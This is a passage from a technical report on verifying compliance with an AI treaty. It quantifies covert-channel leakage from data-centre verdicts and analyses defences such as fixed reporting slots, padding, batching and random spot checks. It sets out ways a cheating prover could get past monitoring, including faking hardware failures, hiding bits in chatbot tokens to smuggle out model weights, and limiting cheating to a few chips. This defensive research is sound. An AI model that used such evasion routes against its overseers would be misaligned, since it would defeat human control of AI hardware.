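Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe entropy as the average surprise of a message. The surprise of an outcome with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A failure that happens once in 1,000 verdicts carries almost 10 bits, while a pass carries only 0.0014 bits because the verifier expected it. The average is

$$H = 0.001 \times 9.97 + 0.999 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

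Timing offers many more possibilities. A device that can report at any second of the day has 86,400 seconds to choose from, so the timing of one report can carry $\log_2 86{,}400 \approx 16.4$ bits.

| What can vary | Most bits per verdict | Most bits per day from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for each of 16,384 chips, failing once in 1,000 | 0.011 | 187 |
| The second at which each of 16,384 chips reports | 16.4 | 269,000 |
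| Pass or fail for the whole site, at a fixed time | 1 | 1 |

The site-wide verdict carries one bit only if passes and failures are equally likely. If the site fails on one day in 1,000, the verdict carries 0.011 bits on average, like any other verdict with that failure rate.

The timing ceiling depends on how precisely the verifier can measure time. With clocks accurate to a millisecond, the ceiling rises to 26.4 bits per verdict and 432,000 bits a day. At 269,000 bits a day, leaking the trillion-parameter model described earlier would still take about 80,000 years. The table leaves out the random numbers in signatures, which malicious firmware could use to send far more.

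### Why honest operation leaks less

If every secure element picks its reporting second at random, the full 269,000 bits a day reveal nothing about the chips' work. What matters is the mutual information between the secret $X$ and the observation $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

This is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the message.

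Suppose each chip mistakenly gets a failing verdict 0.15% of the time when the site is training and 0.05% of the time when it is not, and the site trains on half of all days. The average failure rate is still one in 1,000, but a single verdict now reveals only roughly 0.0002 bits about whether the site is training. About 98% of the verdict's entropy is noise.

All 16,384 verdicts together reveal much more. The verifier would expect about 25 failures on a training day and eight on any other day, so it could tell which kind of day it was about 98% of the time. The verdicts would still reveal only about 0.93 bits, far below the ceiling of 187, because whether the site is training is a yes-or-no fact, which holds at most one bit.

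The same applies to timing. If all the chips report when a shared job ends, their messages reveal only its finishing time, which is worth at most 16.4 bits. To approach 269,000 bits, each chip would have to report at an independently chosen second that encodes a different part of a message, which malicious firmware could do but ordinary work does not.

Malicious firmware could also exceed the 187-bit ceiling, which assumes that only one verdict in 1,000 fails. If the firmware made each chip fail half its checks, the site could send 16,384 bits a day, but that many failures would be hard to miss.

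### Three measures that disagree

Researchers measure leakage in several ways, which can give very different results for the same system. In an invented example, a site is supposed to report its verdict at midnight, but heavy workloads sometimes delay it. The verifier knows from experience that the site runs training on 10% of days.

| What the site is doing | Verdict on time | Verdict late |
|---|---|---|
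| Training | 50% | 50% |
| Not training | 90% | 10% |

Shannon capacity is the most bits per message that a sender could reliably transmit over many messages. It equals the largest mutual information that any mixture of inputs can produce. Here it is about 0.15 bits per verdict, which would require the site to train on about 46% of days. If the site trains on 10% of days, the mutual information is only 0.06 bits per verdict.

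Min-entropy leakage answers a different question, which is how much the message improves the verifier's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), proposed measuring leakage this way because a secret can have high entropy and still be easy to guess. The measure is

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{chance of a correct guess after the message}}{\text{chance of a correct guess before it}}.$$

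Before midnight, the verifier's best guess is that the site is not training, which is right 90% of the time. A late verdict raises the chance of training from 10% to 36%, so "not training" is still the better guess. The verifier makes the same guess whatever it sees, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

Maximal leakage covers a spy whose interests the designer does not know. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it as the largest improvement in guessing any fact that depends on the secret. If a system leaks $\ell$ bits by this measure, no such fact becomes more than $2^\ell$ times as easy to guess. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) gives the formula:

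$$\mathcal{L} = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x P(y \mid x).$$

Adding up the largest probability in each message's column of the table and taking the base-2 logarithm gives $\log_2(0.9 + 0.5)$, or about 0.49 bits.

For example, suppose the site runs ten equally common kinds of job, one of which is training. A spy has a 10% chance of guessing which kind is running. If the spy can see the verdict's timing, they can guess "training" when it is late and one of the other nine kinds when it is on time. This raises their chance of being right to 14%, which is 1.4 times as high.

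The measures can also rank two systems in opposite orders. Issa and colleagues discuss an example from Smith, given here for a 64-bit key. The first system reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise reveals only that the key is not one of those it gives away. The second always reveals exactly nine bits of the key. The second leaks slightly more by mutual information, at 9 bits against about 8.2. Yet an attacker can guess the key at least one time in eight with the first system, and has only one chance in $2^{55}$ with the second.

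Maximal leakage is the safest of the three for a treaty, because the prover cannot know which facts the verifier wants. Issa and colleagues show that its value does not change if the spy picks a target after seeing the message, makes several guesses or needs only an approximate answer. They criticise capacity for counting only facts the receiver can recover reliably.

However, maximal leakage can look alarming even when a spy would learn little. A verdict that fails exactly when the site is doing one particular activity leaks up to one bit by this measure, even if the site does it only once in 1,000 days. If a spy is trying to identify which of 1,000 equally likely activities the site is doing, that bit would only raise the chance of guessing correctly from 0.1% to 0.2%.

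Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate from recorded messages. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to the number of possible messages divided by its logarithm, and to the rarity of the least common secret. If there are 86,400 possible arrival times and the rarest state occurs once in 1,000 days, that means several million observations, ignoring constant factors. The 16,384 chips would take about a year to produce that many, even if their reports were independent. Issa and colleagues therefore suggest considering how easy a defence will be to analyse when designing it.

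### Watching for longer

A leak that reveals little on the first day can become serious over time if the secret stays the same. In *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), Köpf and Basin calculate how much uncertainty an attacker has left after a given number of measurements. Each measurement rules out some of the possible secrets, and the attacker uses the result to choose the next measurement. They developed the method for timing and power attacks on cryptographic hardware.

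A verifier cannot choose its measurements unless it can run a threshold search like the one described earlier, but it can still collect daily verdicts. The next table continues the late-verdict example. We assume that the site either trains throughout the period or not at all, and that each day's delay is independent of the others.

| Days watched | Uncertainty left, in bits | Chance that the best guess is right |
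|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 97% |
| 20 | 0.03 | 99% |

The first verdict does not improve the verifier's guess, but two late verdicts in a row make training the more likely explanation.

The total leak levels off because later verdicts partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. It cannot exceed the 0.47 bits the verifier was missing to begin with, whereas multiplying the first day's leak by 20 would give more than 1.2 bits. If the site decided afresh each day whether to train, each verdict would concern a new secret and the leaks would add up, reaching about 23 bits in a year.

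### Timing channels with random delays

The ceiling of 16.4 bits assumes that each message arrives exactly when the sender intended. In practice, a message may pass through a relay whose processing time varies. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) calculates how much information the timing can still carry in that case.

"Bits through Queues" treats a packet relay as a queue with one server, like a shop with one cashier. The sender encodes a message in the gaps between packets, and the receiver tries to infer those gaps from when the packets leave the relay. For a given average processing time, the capacity is lowest when processing times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones are rare. The capacity in that case is $1/e$ nats per average processing time, or about 0.53 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Telling the sender when each packet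 left does not increase this capacity.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Anantharam and Verdú (1994) considered packets that each contain a single bit. They showed that the queue can carry more bits per second than the number of packets it can process per second, because the timing adds information to the contents, as it also does for one-bit verdicts.

To reach the full capacity, the sender must transmit often. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* gives the formula for a sender that averages $\lambda$ packets a second through an exponential server that can process $\mu$ packets a second:

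$$C(\lambda) = \lambda \log \frac{\mu}{\lambda}.$$

With an average of one message a day and an average processing time of one second, the capacity is 16.4 bits a day, the same as the earlier ceiling. If processing takes an hour on average, the capacity falls to 4.6 bits a day. A device that sends a heartbeat every five seconds on average through the one-second relay could leak about 40,000 bits a day. The formula assumes the sender can vary the gaps freely, so it overstates what a device on a strict timetable could leak.

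Adding further delay reduces the rate but does not eliminate it. Sundaresan and Verdú showed in *Robust decoding for timing channels* (2000) that when a server adds extra time to jam the communication, a sender and receiver can still achieve $1/e$ nats per average total delay. If a one-second relay adds nine seconds on average, the sender's best guaranteed rate falls by a factor of ten, to about 4,600 bits a day.

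### Old government limits on covert channels

The US government has long had numerical guidance on how fast a computer may leak secrets. It appears in the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), which explains the Defense Department's rules for computers that handle classified information. In one example, a program with access to secrets sends a 1 by filling a shared system table. A second program without such access reads the 1 when it fails to open a file. The guide calculates that this could leak 47.6 bits a second on an IBM computer of the time.

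Analysts should calculate the maximum rate, which means ignoring noise and assuming that no other programs are running. They count the number of different transmissions $N(t)$ that fit into a time $t$, and find the value that

$$\frac{\log_2 N(t)}{t}$$

approaches as $t$ grows. The recommended treatment depends on the result:

- Below 0.1 bits a second, the channel is acceptable.
- Above 0.1 bits a second, designers should eliminate the channel if possible and otherwise make its use detectable in audit records.
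- If they cannot eliminate it, they should try to reduce it to one bit a second or less.

By these standards, one chip's timing ceiling of 16.4 bits a day is tiny, at less than 0.0002 bits a second. But together the 16,384 chips could leak up to 3.1 bits a second, well above the upper limit. The official rules did not require analysts to add up separate channels, but the guide says they should when assessing the threat in a particular setting.

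The guide says that no specific policy justifies its limits. They rest mainly on practical grounds, because slowing channels can also slow the computer, and one bit a second seemed acceptable in most settings. At 0.1 bits a second, a 64-bit encryption key would leak in less than 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second for keys that last eight hours. But it considers a leak of 10,000 bits a second negligible for a collection of 10,000 satellite images of crops, because copying one image would take over three minutes.

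The start date of a training run is 8.5 bits, even fewer than a key, so it would leak in 85 seconds at 0.1 bits a second.

### The 2026 estimates for a data centre's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden information could pass through their proposed gateway, which would hold outgoing traffic and release it every 10 milliseconds. In their scenario, a prover runs forbidden work and wants to get the results out of its own data centre. The verifier is trying to stop the leak, so the roles are reversed from most problems with verdicts.

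Cankaya and colleagues assume a link that carries 100 gigabits a second and packets of about 200 bytes, so up to 625,000 packets fit into each 10-millisecond window. A prover that can choose how many packets to send could then signal $\log_2 625{,}000$, or about 19 bits per window, which is about 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections might carry much more. Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing both the order and the number of packets per connection, which would leave mainly the opening and closing of connections as signals.

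The prover could also fake hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues consider 200,000 accelerators answering chatbot requests at full capacity. They found no failure rates for chatbot services, so they use Llama 3's, which gives 96 failures a day. Each fake failure cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, and the choice of where to cut it can encode about 13 bits. The total is about 1,250 bits a day, which they round to one kilobit.

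This assumes that the prover keeps to the normal failure rate to avoid suspicion. It also counts only where each answer stops. A prover that could choose which answer to interrupt, and when, might send more.

Both figures are small compared with what the chatbot's text could leak. Software that checks a model's output must tolerate the rounding differences described earlier, and a prover could exploit this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Across 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the leak would be 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues think this leak could shrink towards zero if chatbots' computations were exactly reproducible.

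The same method of counting distinguishable patterns applies to verdicts, but these numbers are not estimates of what verdicts leak. Verdicts are far fewer than packets, they contain no chatbot text, and the verifier cannot choose when the prover's hardware fails. Suppose an outsider sees 16,384 identical encrypted verdicts leave a site each day and can tell only how many leave in each hour. The hourly counts could then carry at most about 248 bits a day. A verifier that knows which chip sent each verdict could receive up to 75,000 bits a day from the same hourly timing.

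How much leakage is tolerable also depends on who wants the information. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal for verifying how data centres use AI chips, accepts possible covert communication at a few thousand bits a second because this makes the defences much cheaper. At 5,000 bits a second, a prover would need about 50 years to smuggle out a trillion-parameter model, but a spying verifier could receive the start date of a training run in two milliseconds.

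### When one bit is enough

Capacity is a long-run rate, so a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel on which the first bit takes one unit of time to send and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero, so the capacity is zero, yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 units of time. A channel that leaked 100 bits at once and then carried only noise would also have zero capacity.

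Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how many bits a system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. For example, a ten-bit message may be harmless if it takes a week to arrive, but not if it arrives in a second.

The late verdicts show why a treaty would need something similar. The old American limit of 0.1 bits a second is more than 50,000 times their capacity of 0.15 bits a day. But if the verifier concluded that the site was training whenever at least seven of 20 verdicts were late, it would detect 94% of training periods and raise a false alarm in 0.2% of the others. It would usually detect a 90-day run with 70 days still to go. A criterion that forbade leaking one bit within 20 days at 90% accuracy would rule this system out.

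The three numbers do not show what a message is about. One bit might reveal that a cooling fan has broken or that a military training run has begun, and the second could matter more to a rival than thousands of random bits. Moskowitz and Kang suggest a stricter criterion for more sensitive messages. To apply it, the parties would first have to decide which facts they most want to protect.

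## How well do fixed schedules, padding and batching work?

If a data centre sends one message of fixed length at a fixed time each day, an observer learns almost nothing from the message's size or arrival time. This adds little overhead, because a verdict is tiny and can wait a few hours. Similar defences for web browsing have added much more overhead and have often failed, mainly because web pages vary so much in size.

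### A fixed-slot scheme, step by step

The following scheme applies several of the defences described so far to the data centre in the running example. The exact hours are illustrative.

1. At 22:00, every secure element closes its record for the day, whether its accelerator has been training, answering requests or idle.
2. Each secure element runs the same check on a log padded to full length. It then sends a contribution of fixed length to a "combiner", a small group of secure elements inside the data centre.
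3. At 23:00, the combiner stops accepting contributions. Late ones wait for the next day's verdict.
4. If at least 98% of the chips have reported, the combiner produces one verdict for the whole site. Otherwise it produces none.
5. The combiner puts the verdict and the date into a fixed format and signs it, using a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.
6. The prover's gateway checks the signature, pads the message to 1,024 bytes, encrypts it and sends it at midnight. If there is no verdict, the gateway sends 1,024 random bytes instead.

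The prover's gateway does the encrypting because encryption uses random numbers, and firmware from the verifier could hide secrets in them. Only outsiders could mistake the random bytes in step 6 for a verdict. The verifier finds no valid signature in them, so it knows the verdict is missing, and the prover can't use them to fake a pass.

| Clue | What hides it | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
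| When jobs start and stop | All chips report at the same hour | A job that makes many chips miss the cut-off |
| How long the check took | Padded logs and release at midnight | A check that runs past the cut-off |
| Which chips work together | One verdict for the site | A fault that stops more than 2% of chips from reporting |
| Each chip's identity and history | The combiner leaves them out | Changes to the treaty's list of chips |
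| Pass or fail | Encryption, but only from outsiders | The verdict itself, which the verifier reads |

The verifier can see three outcomes: "compliant", "non-compliant" or nothing valid. They carry at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits a day.

An outage matters only if it overlaps the reporting hour. In the invented week, Wednesday afternoon's repair would not have stopped any chip from reporting that night. But if a power cut at 22:30 kept 400 chips from reporting until after the cut-off, the site would get no verdict, because the rule allows only 327 absences.

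New chips are harder to hide. If the prover adds 2,048 accelerators and the treaty's list changes the same day, the verifier learns the date and size of the expansion. The combiner could instead begin supervising the new chips at once but report the new total only at the end of the quarter. The verifier would still learn the size of the expansion, but only the quarter in which it happened.

An observer may also interfere with the schedule. Feigenbaum, Johnson and Syverson (2010) warn in *Preventing Active Timing Attacks in Low-Latency Anonymous Communication* that attackers can break padding schemes by delaying or dropping messages. Suppose the verifier has to supply a fresh random value each day before the checks can start. It could send the value a little later each night until the verdict was not ready by midnight, and so learn how long the checks take. The gateway can prevent this by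 rejecting any value that arrives after 21:00, whatever the chips are doing. A verifier that sent its value late would then lose that day's verdict and learn nothing about the checks.

### Constant-rate traffic on the web

Website fingerprinting uses the size and timing of encrypted traffic to guess which page someone is visiting. BuFLO, a defence from 2012, sends packets of equal size at regular intervals and fills any gaps with dummy data. It continues for a minimum time, or until the page finishes loading if that takes longer.

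Its designers simulated BuFLO on sets of 128 websites, where a random guess is right 0.8% of the time.

| Setting | Extra data | Added delay | Best attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | None | About 97% |
| 1,000-byte packets every 40 ms, no minimum time | 94% | 6.0 seconds | 27% |
| 1,500-byte packets every 20 ms for at least 10 seconds | 419% | 1.2 seconds | 5% |

Even the setting with the highest overhead leaked information, because a page that needed more than ten seconds to load revealed its size by how long it took. The setting with the lowest overhead made total loading time a stronger clue. Loading time had identified only about 10% of websites before the defence, but slowing the traffic exaggerated the differences between sites.

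Tamaraw, a 2014 successor to BuFLO, continues each transfer until the packet count reaches a multiple of a fixed number, so pages of similar size look the same. In one test, researchers added more and more incoming packets to one of two otherwise identical groups of page loads. A simple classifier could tell the groups apart with more than 55% accuracy after 23 extra packets with BuFLO and after 122 with Tamaraw.

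A later paper, *The One-Page Setting*, argues that earlier experiments made the attacker's job too difficult by asking it to distinguish many pages. When the attacker only had to recognise one page, Tamaraw failed too, as did two other defences. This is closer to what a treaty verifier might want to do, since checking whether a site is training also means recognising one activity.

These defences add a lot of traffic because they have to make small pages look like large ones. For example, if a site has four equally popular pages of 1, 2, 4 and 20 megabytes, padding them all to 20 megabytes roughly triples the total traffic, and an attacker who sees only the size has a one in four chance of guessing the page. Padding the three small pages to 4 megabytes and leaving the large one alone adds only 19%, but the attacker is then right half the time, because they always recognise the large page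 and have a one in three chance with the others.

### Why verdicts are cheaper to hide

Verdicts are all about the same size, so padding them to a common length adds a few hundred bytes at most. By contrast, BuFLO's strongest setting sends at least 750 kilobytes in each direction to load one page. The fixed-slot scheme would take about two years to send that much.

Sending a separate message from each chip would also use little bandwidth. At 1,024 bytes each, 16,384 daily messages come to about 17 megabytes. If every chip sent a heartbeat of that size every five seconds, the site would send 290 gigabytes a day, or only 0.03% of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link. Cankaya wants a whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Dummy verdicts would add very little to that cost.

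Delay also matters little to the prover, because nobody at the data centre is waiting for the verdict, whereas someone loading a web page notices an extra six seconds. The drawback is that the verifier learns of violations later.

AI chat providers have less freedom, because their users want to see answers immediately. The random padding that OpenAI and Microsoft adopted against Whisper Leak kept answers fast but only slightly reduced the attack's score. Providers can also send several tokens together, which hides the length and timing of each one but makes the text appear in bursts.

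Cankaya and colleagues recommend grouping tokens for a different reason: to stop the verifier from working out the text from its hashes. Their gateway would give the verifier hashes of a data centre's chatbot traffic. If each hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and find the match. A single specialised chip might try $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ combinations in a month, enough to find most sequences of up to about seven tokens if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step. They therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together. The attack also fails if the message contains something the verifier can't predict, such as an exact timestamp.

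The same trick would work even better on a verdict. If a system published the hash of "compliant" followed by a row of zeros, anyone could compute the same hash and recognise it. Padding with zeros hides a message's length, but concealing which of two possible messages was sent requires encryption with fresh random numbers.

### Slowing down only after a missed deadline

A fixed schedule fails if a check takes longer than the schedule's designers expected. The designers could allow a very long time for every check, but for frequent reports this would waste time nearly every day. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a compromise called predictive mitigation. A device holds back a system's outputs and releases them on a predicted schedule. If an output isn't ready in time, the device switches to a slower schedule and keeps to it until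 another output is late. Askarov and colleagues show that the device can keep leakage below any chosen limit, though a lower limit means worse performance.

In the simplest version, the interval between outputs doubles after every miss. An observer who knows the rules can predict every release time except when a miss will happen, so only the misses carry information. They also become rare. If the first interval is one day, then $m$ misses take at least

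$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{m-1} = 2^m - 1$$

days. In $T$ days there can therefore be at most $\log_2(T+1)$ misses. Each falls on one of $T$ days or never happens, so the total leakage is at most

$$m \log_2(T+1) \le \left(\log_2(T+1)\right)^2 \text{ bits}.$$

The table compares this limit with a system that is free to send or skip each report.

| Reports | Most bits if free to skip | Most misses with doubling | Most bits with doubling |
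|---|---|---|---|
| Daily for one year | 365 | 8 | 68 |
| Daily for ten years | 3,650 | 11 | 130 |
| Every five seconds for one year | 6.3 million | 22 | 497 |

A treaty could not use this version as it stands. After eight misses the site would report only every 256 days, and a cheating prover could cause misses on purpose to escape supervision. It would be better to keep the daily report and double the time allowed for the check, from one hour to two, four, eight and finally 16 hours. The verdict would still arrive every day, and the dates of the four possible changes could carry at most about 30 bits in a year or 43 in ten years. (A check that took more than 16 hours would count as a fault.)

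Even a low limit on total leakage can allow one very damaging leak. If the check exceeds an hour only when a training run uses the whole cluster, the verifier learns from the first miss that such a run has begun. The padded logs in the fixed-slot scheme should prevent this by making every check take the same time. Predictive mitigation is more useful as a fallback, such as when the prover has added chips and nobody is sure how long the slowest check will take.

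### Acknowledgements and the NRL Pump

The verifier also sends messages to the site, such as rule updates, and needs to know whether they arrived. Engineers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. A computer with ordinary security had to send messages to one that held secrets, and nothing secret was supposed to come back. But without acknowledgements, the sender could not tell whether a message had been lost.

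Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, explain how the timing of acknowledgements alone can leak secrets. A malicious program on the computer holding the secrets replies after one unit of time to send a 0 and after two units to send a 1. This carries about 0.69 bits per unit of time. If the program can wait any whole number of units, the limit rises to one bit per unit.

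Their solution, the Pump, sits between the two computers. It stores each incoming message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself, so the secret computer's reply time affects the sender directly only when the buffer is full. To keep the buffer from filling, the Pump adds a random delay to each acknowledgement and adjusts the average delay to match the secret computer's recent speed. This slows an honest sender very little, because it could not have delivered messages faster than the secret computer accepted them.

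The random delay has no upper limit. If it had one, the malicious program could wait until the limit had passed before accepting a message, and the sender would know that the extra delay was a signal.

A malicious program can still slow down on purpose, but this raises the average and slows later signals too. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that in the worst case the Pump cuts the channel's capacity to less than $1/n$ of what it was, where $n$ is the number of messages the buffer can hold. In *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010) later derived an upper limit for certain situations by treating the Pump as a communication system with feedback.

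If an acknowledgement normally takes at least 10 milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the Pump would lower the limit on leakage from 100 bits a second to less than one. But one bit a second is 86,400 bits a day, which is far too much for a treaty. The Pump suits busy links where every acknowledgement has to be quick. A verifier sends only a few messages, so the gateway can acknowledge them all in the midnight report instead.

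Verdicts travelling the other way don't need acknowledgements, because each daily message has room to repeat the past week's verdicts, so losing one message does no harm. The verifier also never has to ask for a message to be resent, so it doesn't get another reply to time.

### Batches full of the observer's own messages

Batching can hide who sent a message as well as when. For example, an international relay could collect verdicts from 100 sites, remove the sites' names, shuffle the verdicts and release them together. Such relays, called mixes, have long been used for anonymous email.

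Attackers can defeat batching by controlling the other messages in the batch. *From a Trickle to a Flood*, by Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson, describes an attacker who can see, delay and insert messages on every link. If a relay waits for 100 messages before forwarding them, the attacker holds back everyone else's and sends 99 of its own along with the target's. It recognises its own messages as they come out, so the remaining one must be the target's.

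A relay that sends a batch at fixed times is even easier to attack. The attacker blocks all the other messages, and the target's message comes out alone. This can also happen without an attacker when traffic is light.

Some relays hold back a random selection of messages, called a pool, each time they send a batch. Serjantov and colleagues consider one that releases 100 messages at a time and keeps 60. An attacker who floods it with 500 messages can expect less than one of the original 60 to remain, and after 900 messages there is a 99% chance that none do. The attacker then sends in the target's message and keeps flooding until that message comes out. The pool doesn't prevent the attack, but it makes the attack slower and forces the attacker to send more messages. It also makes the average message wait 1.6 rounds instead of one.

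A batch hides a message only among others that the observer doesn't control and can't identify. If the verifier and its allies own 95 of the 100 sites, the prover's verdict is hidden among at most five. Inside the prover's own data centre, the verifier can't insert reports, but it may know what many chips are doing. If it is sure that 16,000 of the 16,384 accelerators are running a public chatbot, a count of busy chips hides only what the other 384 are doing.

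The fixed-slot scheme avoids the quiet-night problem because idle chips report too. It also combines the reports inside the data centre, where an outsider can't hold any back, and releases one verdict instead of a count. If the site's verdict is a fail, though, a verifier that is certain all the chips but one complied will know that the remaining chip did not.

### What the anonymity trilemma proves

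Suppose 1,000 people share a relay and one of them sends a message each second. If the relay holds every message for ten seconds, each one is hidden among about ten senders. To hide it among all 1,000, the relay could hold messages for 1,000 seconds, or it could keep the ten-second delay and have everybody send a real or dummy message every ten seconds. The second option would raise traffic from one message a second to 100.

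Das, Meiser and colleagues (2017) prove in *Anonymity Trilemma* that, when an observer can see the whole network, a broad class of systems cannot have strong anonymity, short delays and little extra traffic all at once. Anonymity is "strong" if the observer has only a negligible chance of identifying the sender or recipient.

The proof did not cover systems in which users work together to protect one another. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, shows that such systems can do better than the first result predicts, although its subtitle is "User Coordination is not enough". Chips that follow a common timetable are an extreme case of coordination.

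The trilemma is about hiding who is communicating with whom, so it applies to verdicts only by analogy. The fixed-slot scheme accepts long delays, and its extra traffic is one short report a day from each idle chip. Tamper alarms may have to arrive within seconds, which would require constant traffic instead. A verdict system can handle that traffic, since the heartbeats come to 290 gigabytes a day. An anonymity network that carries web browsing for millions of people can't accept long delays or constant traffic as easily.

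### Re-timing at the gateway

The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would apply a fixed schedule to all traffic leaving a data centre. Its two re-timing stages protect different sides.

The first stops the prover from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work. It collects packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule at the link's full speed, which removes any message hidden in the gaps between them. It also overwrites parts of each packet that the sender could otherwise choose freely. For example, a computer typically picks each internet connection's port number from about 28,000 possibilities. By choosing the number deliberately, the prover could send almost 15 bits per connection. The gateway replaces it with a random one and keeps a table of the originals so replies still reach the right program.

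The second stage, the "Timing Warden", belongs to the prover. It re-times the hashes on their way to the verifier, in case the verifier's hashing device varies its delays to leak the prover's secrets.

The earlier estimates showed that the prover could still signal through packet counts, packet order, the opening and closing of connections, and faked failures. A verdict stream can avoid most of these. If it sends one message a day, the prover can't vary the number or order of messages. If it uses a permanent one-way link, there are no connections to open or close. The prover could still fake failures, but the verifier would see each one as a missing verdict.

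Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile, so they focus on stopping large leaks. The verdict link needs a much stricter schedule, because a spying verifier may want only a few bits. A schedule with 10-millisecond windows gives 8.64 million chances a day to send a signal, compared with one for a single daily slot at midnight.

No one has yet tested the complete gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical data-centre link, though other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at the higher speed. Speed would not be an obstacle for a verdict link, which would need to carry only a kilobyte a day. Engineers could build the verdict link first and let both sides' security experts attack it before anyone attempts the full gateway.

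## Can delayed, regular reports still catch violations?

Weekly reports can catch a violation that lasts for weeks, as long as the prover cannot predict which parts of its work the hardware will examine. They are bad at catching violations that end within hours, or tampering that destroys the evidence before the next report. The parties to a treaty therefore have to decide which failures can wait for a weekly report.

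### Why the two sides want different timetables

The prover wants reports that are rare, regular and combined, because each of these properties hides more of its activity. The verifier wants reports that are prompt, unpredictable and specific enough to identify the building to inspect.

Harack and colleagues divide the process into four moments. The prover applies the rule, commits to a record of what it did, lets the verifier check that record and, if the check fails, faces enforcement. The verifier usually wants short gaps between these moments because a cheating prover can exploit the delay, while the prover usually wants longer gaps to protect its secrets. The start date of a training run, for example, is worth much less to a rival once the finished model is on sale. But both sides may come to prefer short gaps, because frequent exchanges can make cooperation more stable.

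### Random checks, fixed publication

The two sides can schedule the checks separately from the reports. A secure element can count operations continuously, but rerunning a recorded computation to see what it did takes about as much computing as the original, so the hardware can rerun only a sample.

One way to arrange this is to combine the random spot checks that Cankaya proposes with the fixed-slot scheme described earlier:

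1. Every hour, protected hardware at the site stores a hash of the chips' work. The prover keeps the full record and cannot alter it without causing a mismatch.
2. At the end of the week, the hardware selects 1% of the hours, using random numbers from both sides as described earlier.
3. The hardware examines the records for those hours. If the prover cannot produce a record that matches its hash, the check fails.
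4. One verdict leaves the site at midnight on Sunday, whatever the result. It does not show which hours the hardware selected.

The hardware should select which records to request as late as possible. If it made a request on Tuesday for the record of an incriminating hour, the prover would have until Sunday to prepare an excuse or rush to finish its forbidden work.

If each hour has an independent 1% chance of selection, a violation lasting 300 hours escapes only if the hardware passes over all 300. The chance of catching it is

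$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

Three hundred hours is 12.5 days, and publishing the result may take up to seven more. The verifier therefore has a 95% chance of learning about such a violation within 19.5 days of its start. It will often learn sooner, since a violation that begins just after one report and continues all week has an 82% chance of showing up in the next.

### Short violations and small groups of chips

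The next table shows how the odds change with the length of the violation. The second column assumes that the prover uses the whole cluster in the running example.

| Length of violation | Share of the $10^{26}$ FLOP limit it could use | Chance of detection, 1% of hours checked | Chance of detection, 5% of hours checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.02% | 1% | 5% |
| 24 hours | 0.6% | 21% | 71% |
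| 100 hours | 2.4% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 hours | 7% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The weak results in the top rows hardly matter for a limit on total computation, because nobody can train a very large model in a day. They matter much more for rules about how the prover uses its models. Secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign, might take only minutes, and Cankaya considers it the hardest violation to detect.

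A prover cannot safely repeat a short violation many times, though, because the chance of detection depends on the total hours of cheating. Thirteen separate days add up to 312 hours, which gives a 96% chance of detection. Even a low chance may deter a state that badly wants to avoid exposure. In the deterrence model Cankaya uses, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At a 21% chance of detection, the loss would have to be about five times the gain.

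The prover could also cheat on only a few chips, such as 164 of the 16,384 (1%) for 300 hours. If the hardware examines one random chip in each selected hour, the chance of detection falls to 3%. Examining 100 random chips instead of one raises the chance to 85%.

These figures assume that the hardware recognises every violation it examines. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, distinguishes the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective. If each check has an independent 80% chance of recognising the violation, the 95% in the example falls to 91%. But if the prover has a disguise that always works, taking more samples does not help.

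Harack and colleagues recommend running independent methods in parallel, so that a cheat has to defeat them all. For example, in the simulations described earlier, a building-wide power meter caught at least 87% of disguised training runs over a full day. If the meter's mistakes were independent of the sampling, combining it with sampling 1% of hours would catch about 90% of day-long secret training runs, compared with 21% for the sampling alone. The meter's readings would have to stay inside the site to protect the prover.

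### One verdict for the whole site

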